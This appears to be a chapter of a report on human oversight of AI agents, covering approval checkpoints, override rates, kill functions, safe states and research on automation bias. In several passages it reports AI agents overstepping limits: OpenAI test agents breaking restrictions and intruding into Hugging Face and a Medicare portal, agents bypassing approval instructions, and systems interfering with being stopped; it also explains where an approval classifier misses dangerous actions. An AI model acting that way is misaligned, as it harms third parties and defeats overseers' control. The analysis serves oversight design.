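An organisation cannot tell how many errors the monitor missed by counting alarms. In the original example, 9,415 decisions a day raise no alarm, and 10 of them are wrong. Someone who read 100 of these at random every day would find an error about once every nine days, and at three minutes each the reading would take five hours a day. This is a slow way to find individual errors, but it lets the organisation estimate the monitor's miss rate in real use. IMDA also wants people to review some of an agent's behaviour, because they may notice kinds of problems that nobody anticipated when setting the alarms.

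### Two intrusions and their late discovery

Beginning on 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff investigated but decided the test did not need to stop. An internal team had already seen agents breaking their restrictions a month earlier.

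OpenAI therefore had a record, a tool that picked out the right part of it, and people who looked, yet the warning did not lead anyone to stop the test. OpenAI later acknowledged that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The June alert probably looks more obvious now than it did then, especially if the staff were used to false alarms. But the alert and the team's observation were stronger evidence together than either was alone, and a good escalation route would have sent both to the same person.

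OpenAI (2026) confirms that Hugging Face's security team and its AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, records that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether it had been affected, but realised only on 20 July that its own agents had caused the breach. OpenAI thus took nine days to connect its agents with an intrusion that Hugging Face had already stopped.

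In the Australian case, the delay lasted months. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, on 19 June 2026, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents the government released. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of its agents' past activity. On 10 September, 83 days after the access, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The agency's staff saw the email the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

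The portal's operator had not noticed the breach itself. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The warning email was correct and fairly detailed. But it went to an address for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day and which also attracted hoaxes, as Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports.

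The Australian government's review recommended mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within fixed periods, according to the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. To capture incidents like the Hugging Face breach, such a rule would have to cover models still being tested. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's incident-reporting duty for the most powerful general-purpose models applies only once a model is on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the breach was never on the market.

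A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay in the Medicare case. If OpenAI had been required to report within 15 days of becoming aware, as EU deployers of high-risk systems generally will be, it would have had to send its email by about 27 August, and Services Australia would have learned of the access two weeks sooner. But up to 54 days had passed before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done, and only better monitoring by OpenAI or Services Australia could have shortened that period.

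## Approving, overriding and stopping

An overseer's options depend on how far the system has got when she acts. An approval requirement prevents the system from taking an action until she consents. An override replaces or disregards an output the system has already produced, such as a recommended refusal. An interruption pauses or stops the system while it is working. A reversal undoes an action after it has taken effect.

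An official at the benefits agency might do all four in one day. She withholds approval when she declines to release a payment, and overrides the system when she changes a recommended refusal to a grant. If she suspends the agent halfway through a claim, she interrupts it. If she recovers money that it paid to the wrong person, she reverses what it did. She needs different things for each:

| Intervention | Time | Information | Authority | Reversibility |
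|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The action can wait for her | What the action will do, and to whom | To refuse | Not needed, so approval suits actions that nobody can undo |
| Override | She sees the output before anyone acts on it | The evidence behind the output | To decide differently | Needed only if someone has already acted on the output |
| Interruption | She can react before much harm builds up | What the system is doing now | To halt the whole system | Needed for whatever the system did before it stopped |
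| Reversal | She finds the error before its effects spread | A record of each action and of how things stood before it | To correct the result | Essential |

A conscientious overseer can still fail at approving, overriding or stopping an AI system. Suppose an agent asks an official to approve a payment, and the request shows the claimant's name and the amount but not that the agent changed the claimant's bank details an hour earlier. The official has time and authority, but approves the payment without knowing that it will go to the wrong account.

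People can't override an output they never see. According to an IMDA case study, X0PA, which sells AI recruitment software, shows recruiters the reasons for its ranking of applicants and lets them override it. It also trains them to recognise that its agents can misinterpret unusual careers. But a recruiter with 500 applicants may read only the top 30, and would then miss an applicant ranked 400th because the software misinterpreted an unusual career.

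Stopping the agent partway through a task can cause harm. If an official stops it after it has cancelled a claimant's old payment arrangement but before it has set up the new one, the claimant is not paid.

Reversal fails when an action that looks reversible has irreversible effects. Dayos, an automation company, sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether human review is feasible. Its agent handles 60 per cent of them without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30 per cent, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, such as security changes. This is a sensible way to match the intervention to the action, but the first group, which Dayos considers fully reversible, includes requests for access. If the agent let an employee into the wrong folder, the company could withdraw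 the access a week later, but the employee might already have read the files.

### Singapore's guidance on approvals

Singapore launched the first version of IMDA's framework for AI agents in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from the country's digital ministry. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, and IMDA updated it on 5 June. The framework is guidance, and it assumes that people cannot continuously oversee everything that agents do at scale. IMDA therefore recommends approval checkpoints, points at which the agent must wait for a person's consent, for four kinds of action:

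- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments
- unusual actions, such as opening a database outside the agent's work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions that users have chosen to approve themselves, such as purchases above a certain amount

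The benefits agency has to choose which steps officials approve. Its agent takes about 60 recorded steps per claim, or 2.4 million a year. If an official spent three minutes on each step, the agency would need 120,000 hours a year, which is more than 70 full-time posts. If officials approved only the payment and the decision letter for each claim, they would handle 80,000 requests a year, which would take 4,000 hours, or between two and three posts.

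Checkpoints apply to an agent's actions, but its worst mistake may be an omission. The agent that gives up after one unanswered request for hospital records, for example, has taken no high-stakes or irreversible action. The official can notice the mistake only when the agent asks to send the refusal letter, and only if that request mentions the missing records.

IMDA advises that approval requests should be short and clear, without long logs or raw data, but should include useful extras such as the risk of the action or a confidence score. The person can approve or reject a simple action, but for an agent's plan, it may be better to let them edit it before the agent starts. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written justification for either decision. If only rejections needed one, a tired official would have a good motive to approve.

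The framework also recommends denying an action by default when the approval process fails, for example because no supervisor can be reached or no approval policy covers the action. This works well when doing nothing is harmless. If the agent tries to end a claimant's payments on a Sunday and nobody is on duty, the payments should continue until Monday. But if the agent tries to make an emergency payment to a claimant who has no money for food, the same default leaves her without it. The agency would have to work out which kinds of action cause harm if they aren't approved in time, and keep someone on call for those.

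An agent might also ignore a checkpoint. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA recommends enforcing approvals through system-level controls where possible, since an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. The benefits agency could have its payment software reject any transfer that lacks an official's authorisation, regardless of the agent's instructions. IMDA wants organisations to test such controls before deployment by attempting actions that the controls should block.

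### Permissions in Tencent's coding assistant

Coding agents have given companies a lot of experience with approvals, because a programmer may receive dozens of approval requests in an afternoon. IMDA's framework gives the example of CodeBuddy, a coding assistant made by the Chinese technology company Tencent and used by its own engineers. CodeBuddy can write, test and deploy code, and its default permissions depend on the action.

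CodeBuddy can read files without approval, but it needs approval to modify files, send requests to websites, or run commands in the shell, the text interface through which programs control a computer. Approval to modify files expires at the end of the session, but the user can make approval to run shell commands permanent for a project or a command. The user also sets rules that allow external tools, deny them or make CodeBuddy ask first, and confirms that a newly connected tool server is trustworthy.

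How long these approvals last does not closely match the risk. Permission to run a shell command can last indefinitely, while permission to edit a file lapses within the session, even though a shell command can delete an entire folder. Tencent partly compensates by monitoring commands in real time. In its example, a developer has permanently allowed a command that fetches a page of documentation. If a later command fetches the same page but also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again.

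Users can also make the permissions looser or stricter for each project. Tencent suggests looser settings for a prototype with no access to live systems, and stricter ones where the assistant can reach passwords or sensitive data. This reduces requests but relies on someone noticing when a prototype has become a live product.

For complex commands, CodeBuddy shows a plain-language explanation that includes any side effects. In one of Tencent's examples, the assistant explains that a long line of code makes a full backup of a database and leaves the original unchanged. Few people outside the profession could work that out from the command itself. The explanation helps if it is accurate, but a user who reads only the explanation is approving the assistant's description of the command without checking the command itself.

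### What a low override rate shows

Because approvers can become careless, IMDA recommends auditing them. An organisation can measure how often people reject or modify an agent's actions (the human override rate) and how long they take to respond. IMDA warns that a low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping and short response times may indicate automation bias or fatigue.

But as with the record of departures that Spain's AESIA recommends, a low rate may also mean that the system is good. Suppose three officials at the benefits agency each receive 1,000 requests:

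| Official | Wrong requests | Requests she rejects | Override rate | Wrong requests she catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every request | 20 | The 20 wrong ones | 2% | 20 |
| Rejects 20 at random to look busy | 20 | 20, nearly all of them correct | 2% | Probably none |
| Reads every request from a better system | 2 | The 2 wrong ones | 0.2% | 2 |

The first two officials have the same override rate, although one is excellent and the other useless. A manager who saw only the rates would investigate the third official, who has the lowest rate but has made no mistakes.

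Response times can help distinguish the first official from the second, but the agency should compare times only between requests of the same kind. Two seconds is long enough to approve a request to open a file but far too short for a refusal on medical grounds.

IMDA also suggests using data analysis to find people whose decisions differ strongly from the norm. If nine officials each reject 1 per cent of requests and a tenth rejects 6 per cent, the tenth may be obstructive, badly trained, or the only one who reads the requests carefully. The organisation cannot tell which without checking some of the requests itself, including ones that the other nine approved.

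The best solution is to find out how many requests were wrong, through planted errors or a blind second review of a random sample. The AI company Anthropic tested approvers with planted errors on a large scale.

### Approval fatigue among programmers

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's early post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

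The 97 per cent figure is ambiguous, as any low override rate is, because most of the commands were probably harmless. But users rejected 39 per cent of the whole plans that Claude Code presented. The difference suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't prove that they are better at catching danger in them. A plan is easier to understand than a single command, and a user may reject one simply because she would prefer another solution.

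Many users had also stopped approving actions individually, so a company that relied on approval requests as its safeguard would often have been unprotected. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

To test how well people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it.

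The testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue can explain that decline, but not why even relatively fresh testers approved about five dangerous commands out of six. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared much because they had nothing of their own to lose in a test environment. An engineer who could delete her employer's database might be more careful. Sending approvers fewer requests should therefore help somewhat, but an organisation may also need clearer requests and approvers who know the subject.

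### Automated screening of requests

Anthropic responded by having software screen the requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company introduced this "auto mode" as a preview in March 2026 and made it available to all Claude Code users in July. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team subscriptions. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

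In the version that Anthropic first described, reading files and editing within the user's project need no check, partly because programmers can review and undo such edits. Most other actions go to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block them. It makes a quick yes-or-no decision on each action, then more thoroughly examines any it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to allow an action. Tencent's users do receive an explanation, because they might not understand the command without it.

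When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to step in. If no user is present, the program ends the session.

In the experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only six of the 116 that the classifier allowed. If Anthropic had used both, human review would have reduced the number of dangerous commands that got through from 116 to 110, a very small reduction given that it required the attention of 1,053 people.

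These results come from the company that sells the product, and the classifier did less well in an earlier test on real mistakes. Anthropic had collected a small sample of 52 cases in which its agent went further than the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17 per cent of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had written as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

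Like any alarm, the classifier involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed mistakes. In the earlier test on 10,000 real actions, its quick first stage blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless ones. The second stage cut this to 0.4 per cent but raised the share of real mistakes missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who choose auto mode may use the agent for different work.

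Automated screening is probably an improvement for programmers who would have clicked "approve" anyway, but less clearly so for those who read each request carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In auto mode, a person no longer approves most actions, so using it would not satisfy an organisation's rule that a person must approve every change.

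Another way to reduce approval requests is to limit the damage an agent can do. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, lets its programmers run coding agents in sandboxes, closed environments where the agent can execute some commands without constantly asking for approval. IMDA reports that GovTech did this to reduce approvers' workload. Approvers can then focus on actions that affect something outside the sandbox.

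### Why a stop needs a safe state

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to halt a system in a safe state, which assumes such a state exists. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, defines a safe state as one that "does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control". It classes a state as unsafe if nobody can tell whether it is safe.

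A system can fail to do its job and still be in a safe state. The specification's example is a credit system that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant won't repay. The benefits agency could not simply adopt this reasoning, because a blocked payment is one of the main harms it has to prevent. Designers have to decide what counts as safe for each use.

In trading, the basic safe state is to have no orders waiting in the market. *Kill functionality*, an article in the EU's rules on algorithmic trading, requires investment firms to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues they use. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, which lets them stop one faulty algorithm and leave the rest of their business running. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, described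 an effective kill function as essential for managing risk and protecting orderly markets in a 2017 answer, also titled *Kill functionality*.

The function covers only orders that nobody has yet accepted. Once a trade has gone through, the firm owns the shares it bought or owes the shares it sold, and cancelling its other orders doesn't change that. A trading venue can reverse trades in some cases. FCA's *Prevention of disorderly trading conditions* (2017), the British financial regulator's copy of EU rules, lists the power to cancel or revoke transactions when the venue's own volatility controls or trading system malfunction, so a firm whose own software has gone wrong cannot count on it.

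A moving car has no comparable off switch, because if its software shut down on a motorway, nobody would be steering. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* therefore sets out what happens instead in cars with automated lane keeping, which steer within a lane while the driver may be doing something else. The car first issues a transition demand, a request that the driver take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car comes to a controlled stop through a minimum-risk manoeuvre. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to United Nations records.

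The driver may need time to understand the traffic around her. At 60 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 167 metres in ten seconds, so it has to keep driving safely after it issues a demand for her to take over. To get her attention, the regulation also requires any built-in screens she was using for other activities to switch off as soon as the car issues the demand, according to UNECE.

For the benefits agency's agent, a safe state would be between the two. Existing payments should continue, but the agent should make no new refusals and send no letters. It should also complete or undo any half-finished change. ISO/IEC's specification calls an operation atomic if the system is certain to perform all of it or none of it. If the agency's software treated a change of payment arrangement as atomic, an official could stop the agent at any moment without leaving a claimant between two arrangements.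 Staff would still have to take over the undecided claims, because a state that is safe for an afternoon may no longer be safe after a month.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than 460 million dollars because of 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US financial regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

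In the preceding days, Knight had installed new software on seven of the eight servers in its order router, the system that sent orders to the market. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once activated the old code, so when the first suitable orders arrived, the eighth server started running the old code. That code no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept sending new ones.

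The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it would have to buy back. The loss came from these positions. A perfect kill function would have prevented further trades, but Knight would still have had to reverse the trades made before someone used it.

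Knight received warnings before the market opened at 9.30 that morning. From about 8.01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the router and named the old code, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. The account had a limit of 2 million dollars, but the monitoring screen did not display the limit, and exceeding it did not stop the trading. Knight's unwanted positions grew by more than 2 million dollars per second on average. An automatic stop tied to the limit could have acted almost at once, before a person could have read the number.

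Staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code on those servers too and made the problem worse. According to the SEC, Knight had no procedures for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and its technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They were probably trying to restore service for customers, which is reasonable in an ordinary fault. With a rule to disconnect first and look for the cause afterwards, they would not have had to decide whether to keep the router running during the repair.

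### Thirty actions before the stop

An AI agent works much more slowly than Knight's router, but it can still do a lot before a person reacts. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions a minute, and a person needs 90 seconds to notice a problem and stop it. The agent will have taken 30 actions by then. If one in ten is irreversible, three cannot be undone.

| Arrangement | Actions before the stop | Irreversible actions, on average |
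|---|---|---|
| A person stops the agent after 90 seconds | 30 | 3 |
| The person needs only 45 seconds | 15 | 1.5 |
| The organisation limits the agent to 4 actions a minute | 6 | 0.6 |
| Software stops the agent after 6 seconds | 2 | 0.2 |
| Nobody notices for 8 hours | 9,600 | 960 |

Faster reactions help, but none of these arrangements guarantees that the agent will do nothing irreversible. Requiring approval before each irreversible action could provide that guarantee, but the agent would send the approver about two requests a minute, too many to read carefully. The approvers' behaviour in Anthropic's experiment suggests what might happen then. The organisation could slow the agent down or make more of its actions reversible. If the benefits agency held its letters for a day, an official who stopped the agent could also withdraw the letters it had just written.

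The calculation also assumes that the problem is visible from the first wrong action. If each action looks normal and only the pattern is wrong, the 90 seconds start much later.

### Handing over control

When a system is stopped, someone else often has to take over its work. ISO/IEC calls this a transfer of control and divides it into two parts. In an engagement of control, a controller, which can be an authorised person or another machine, takes over a set of control points. These are the parts of a system through which someone can direct it, such as a switch or a software function. In a disengagement, a controller releases them.

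A transfer of control changes who can direct the system without changing what the system does. If an official takes over payments from an automated controller that runs the agent overnight, the controller must release the payment function and she must take control of it before she can block a payment. If the controller releases the function too early, nobody is in charge of payments for a while. If it never releases it, she might cancel a payment that the controller then sends again. An engagement can therefore include confirmation that control has passed to the new controller.

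The specification lists the drawbacks of a transfer, including the time and energy it takes and its effects on the surroundings, and says that a transfer should ideally interrupt both sides as little as possible. There can also be uncertainty on both sides. The official may not know which payments are already on their way, and the software may not detect whether she is at her desk or has merely left her screen on.

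A person can control a system only if it shows its state in a form they can use and accepts and carries out their instructions. Knight's monitoring screen largely failed to show the system's state usefully, because it displayed positions but not their limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The specification defines a system as being in an "out of control state" when it cannot receive or execute feasible instructions, for example because of a lost connection, a defect or a security problem. A stop rule also works only if the system does not interfere with being stopped, and some systems have interfered in tests.

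Designers of systems based on deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, cannot determine all the outputs a model might produce, so they cannot list every state in advance or test a handover from each one. The specification allows for failed transitions, after which a system might return to its earlier state and try again. For the benefits agency, that could mean going back to an agent that is still sending wrong refusals. It would be safer to follow the example of the lane-keeping rules. If no official confirmed within ten minutes that she had taken over, the software would keep existing payments going and block everything else the agent tried to do.

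## Whether human overseers catch errors, and who answers when they do not

Rules that require human oversight depend on an argument that their drafters rarely spell out. It has four premises:

1. The system makes errors that matter.
2. A person who checks its output can recognise them.
3. She acts on what she recognises.
4. She corrects more errors than she adds.

If all four are true, oversight reduces harm. If one is false, oversight may change nothing or even make decisions worse.

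*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidelines and manuals that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials can depart from the machine's advice, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. None requires anyone to test, before a system goes into use, whether people can oversee it. Green also reviewed research on how people use algorithms and concluded that most of it contradicts the policies' assumption that people can provide this oversight. He did not pool the experiments statistically, and many of them concern risk scores and other tools older than today's language models, so his conclusion needs checking against newer evidence.

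### Systems make errors, but so do people

AI systems make errors. Detroit's police chief once admitted that his department's facial recognition system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, as Green recounts. Newer systems are far better, but they still fail at some ordinary tasks. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company supervised an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer, even though a person could step in and correct the agent. This is not a typical failure rate, because the researchers had chosen tasks that sometimes caused errors.

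Human overseers make errors too. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The trial tested GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed. In a 2026 trial, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the combination still did not clearly outperform the AI alone. A doctor overseeing such a system may therefore make more mistakes than the system she is checking.

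### Recognising an error

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Few hospitals would buy a system that was wrong in 30 per cent of cases, so these results are hard to apply to practice. Rarer errors might be even harder to catch, though, because readers would expect them less.

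Programmers have similar trouble with coding agents. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python six short tasks to complete with an agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two its code visibly failed an automatic check, and in two its code passed the check but contained a hidden defect. Although the instructions explained that passing the check did not prove the code correct, participants resolved only 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39 per cent.

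Participants rarely realised they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. An employer therefore can't identify poor reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are. Beginners in Python resolved 17 per cent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, but previous experience with AI agents made no difference.

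Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the gap doesn't show how much reading more slowly would help. Participants also spent a larger share of the successful tasks without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so keystroke counts would be a poor measure of a reviewer's diligence.

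A passed test can mislead reviewers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) documents developers who treat test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. An agent's description of its work can also mislead them. Participants who had accepted a wrong answer often told Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A benefits official might accept an agent's decision to refuse benefits after reading that it "requested the hospital records and assessed the evidence", even though the hospital never replied.

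Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They measured its effects with Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations; by convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The 12 participants found errors faster with the new display (g = −0.65), but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). The sample is too small to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy, but the increase in misplaced confidence suggests that displays shouldn't be judged by how much reviewers like them.

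Automation bias is not universal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks like those in their own work, while several of the nine used online workers who had little reason to care about the result. *Black Box Warning* offers some evidence from practice, citing an older study in which clinicians accepted only a quarter of a machine's wrong diagnoses of an irregular heartbeat.

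In a more recent clinical trial, doctors received a language model's assessment of each patient before the consultation. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier could hardly distinguish these doctors' notes from those of doctors who didn't receive the assessment. So the doctors were probably not copying the model, but the comparison doesn't show how many of its errors they noticed.

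### Acting on what one sees

A reviewer who suspects an error may still not correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. This supports the concern that officials will approve too readily if only rejections need a written justification.

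The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers would act against discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train models that predicted who would be a good employee or borrower. The "generic" models took into account gender and nationality, which the "fair" models left out.

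In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed. A third of the professionals worked without AI, a third with a fair model and a third with a generic one. The researchers told the group with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

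The warning did not prevent discrimination. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With a fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans remained. With a generic model, which strongly favoured men, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. They followed the generic models as readily as the fair ones.

Yet they did not follow either model blindly. Even when a model's overall grade for one applicant was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Following the model would have earned most of them more money. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The two findings are compatible, because a weak influence on each choice can still change who gets jobs and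 loans. However, the stakes were a few euros, and real recruiters can meet the applicants.

Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest another reason people might not act. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. A recruiter with that attitude might notice that the software ranks foreign applicants lower and treat this as company policy. The interviewees also wanted clearer advice on when to override an AI system.

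### Corrections and new errors

An overseer who acts can also change decisions that were right. Let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those that she corrects, and *f* the share of right decisions that she wrongly changes. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

If she corrects 40 per cent of wrong decisions, about the rate in the programming experiment, her margin for mistakes depends heavily on how good the system is:

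| System's error rate | Wrong decisions in 1,000 | Wrong decisions she corrects | Right decisions she can spoil before review does net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 20 of 950 (2.1%) |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 4 of 990 (0.4%) |

An official who corrects 40 per cent of a system's errors and wrongly changes 1 per cent of its correct decisions would improve a system with a 5 per cent error rate. In 1,000 decisions, she would correct 20 errors and add nine or ten. If the provider then cut the error rate to 1 per cent, she would correct four errors and add about ten, making the results worse. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but a benefits agency might accept ten extra overpayments to prevent four wrongful refusals.

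*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on how well people and AI perform together. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23).

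The average effect of human-AI combinations was negative (−0.27) in tasks where people chose between fixed options. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, it was positive (0.19) but not significantly different from zero. Deciding a benefits claim is a task of the first kind.

What mattered most was which of the two was better alone. If the people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). If the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same set-up for different tasks:

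| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it. If true, it would be a problem for oversight because, as Bainbridge points out, companies automate the tasks that machines do better than people.

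Results varied widely between the experiments, and the AI systems tested are now several years old. In more than 95 per cent of the set-ups, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the findings apply much better to officials in the loop than to those who only watch. The findings also concern average performance. A reviewer who is worse than the system overall might still be better at a recognisable group of cases, such as claims with an unusual letter in the file, and an agency could send that reviewer only those cases. Vaccaro and colleagues found just three experiments that divided the work in advance, and the average gain (0.22) was too uncertain to show that dividing the work helps.

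Professionals' overrides in real decisions have also had mixed results. According to Green, staff at an American child-welfare agency corrected many of an algorithm's errors. But judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which led to more people in jail. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

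A reviewer can improve individual decisions and still do harm if her presence persuades people to accept a system they should have rejected. Green gives the example of the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which in 2016 allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, in sentencing. The court was worried about the tool's errors and biases, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the challenged sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that all the court's worries return if it does.

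### What helps overseers

One of the better-supported measures is to have reviewers form their own judgement before they see the system's. This reduces over-reliance, according to the research summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), and Green also considers it promising. Showing the system's judgement first may also work. *AI Consilium* reports that in the 2026 trial with doctors, AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, both as a first opinion and as a second one.

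Learning about their own failures may also help overseers. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results from the first three of six tasks, the share of hidden defects participants resolved rose from 28 to 51 per cent in the other three. The study had no comparison group without this feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the gain. Participants' confidence hardly changed, which suggests that they became better at finding defects but not at knowing when they had missed one. General training has clearer limits. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

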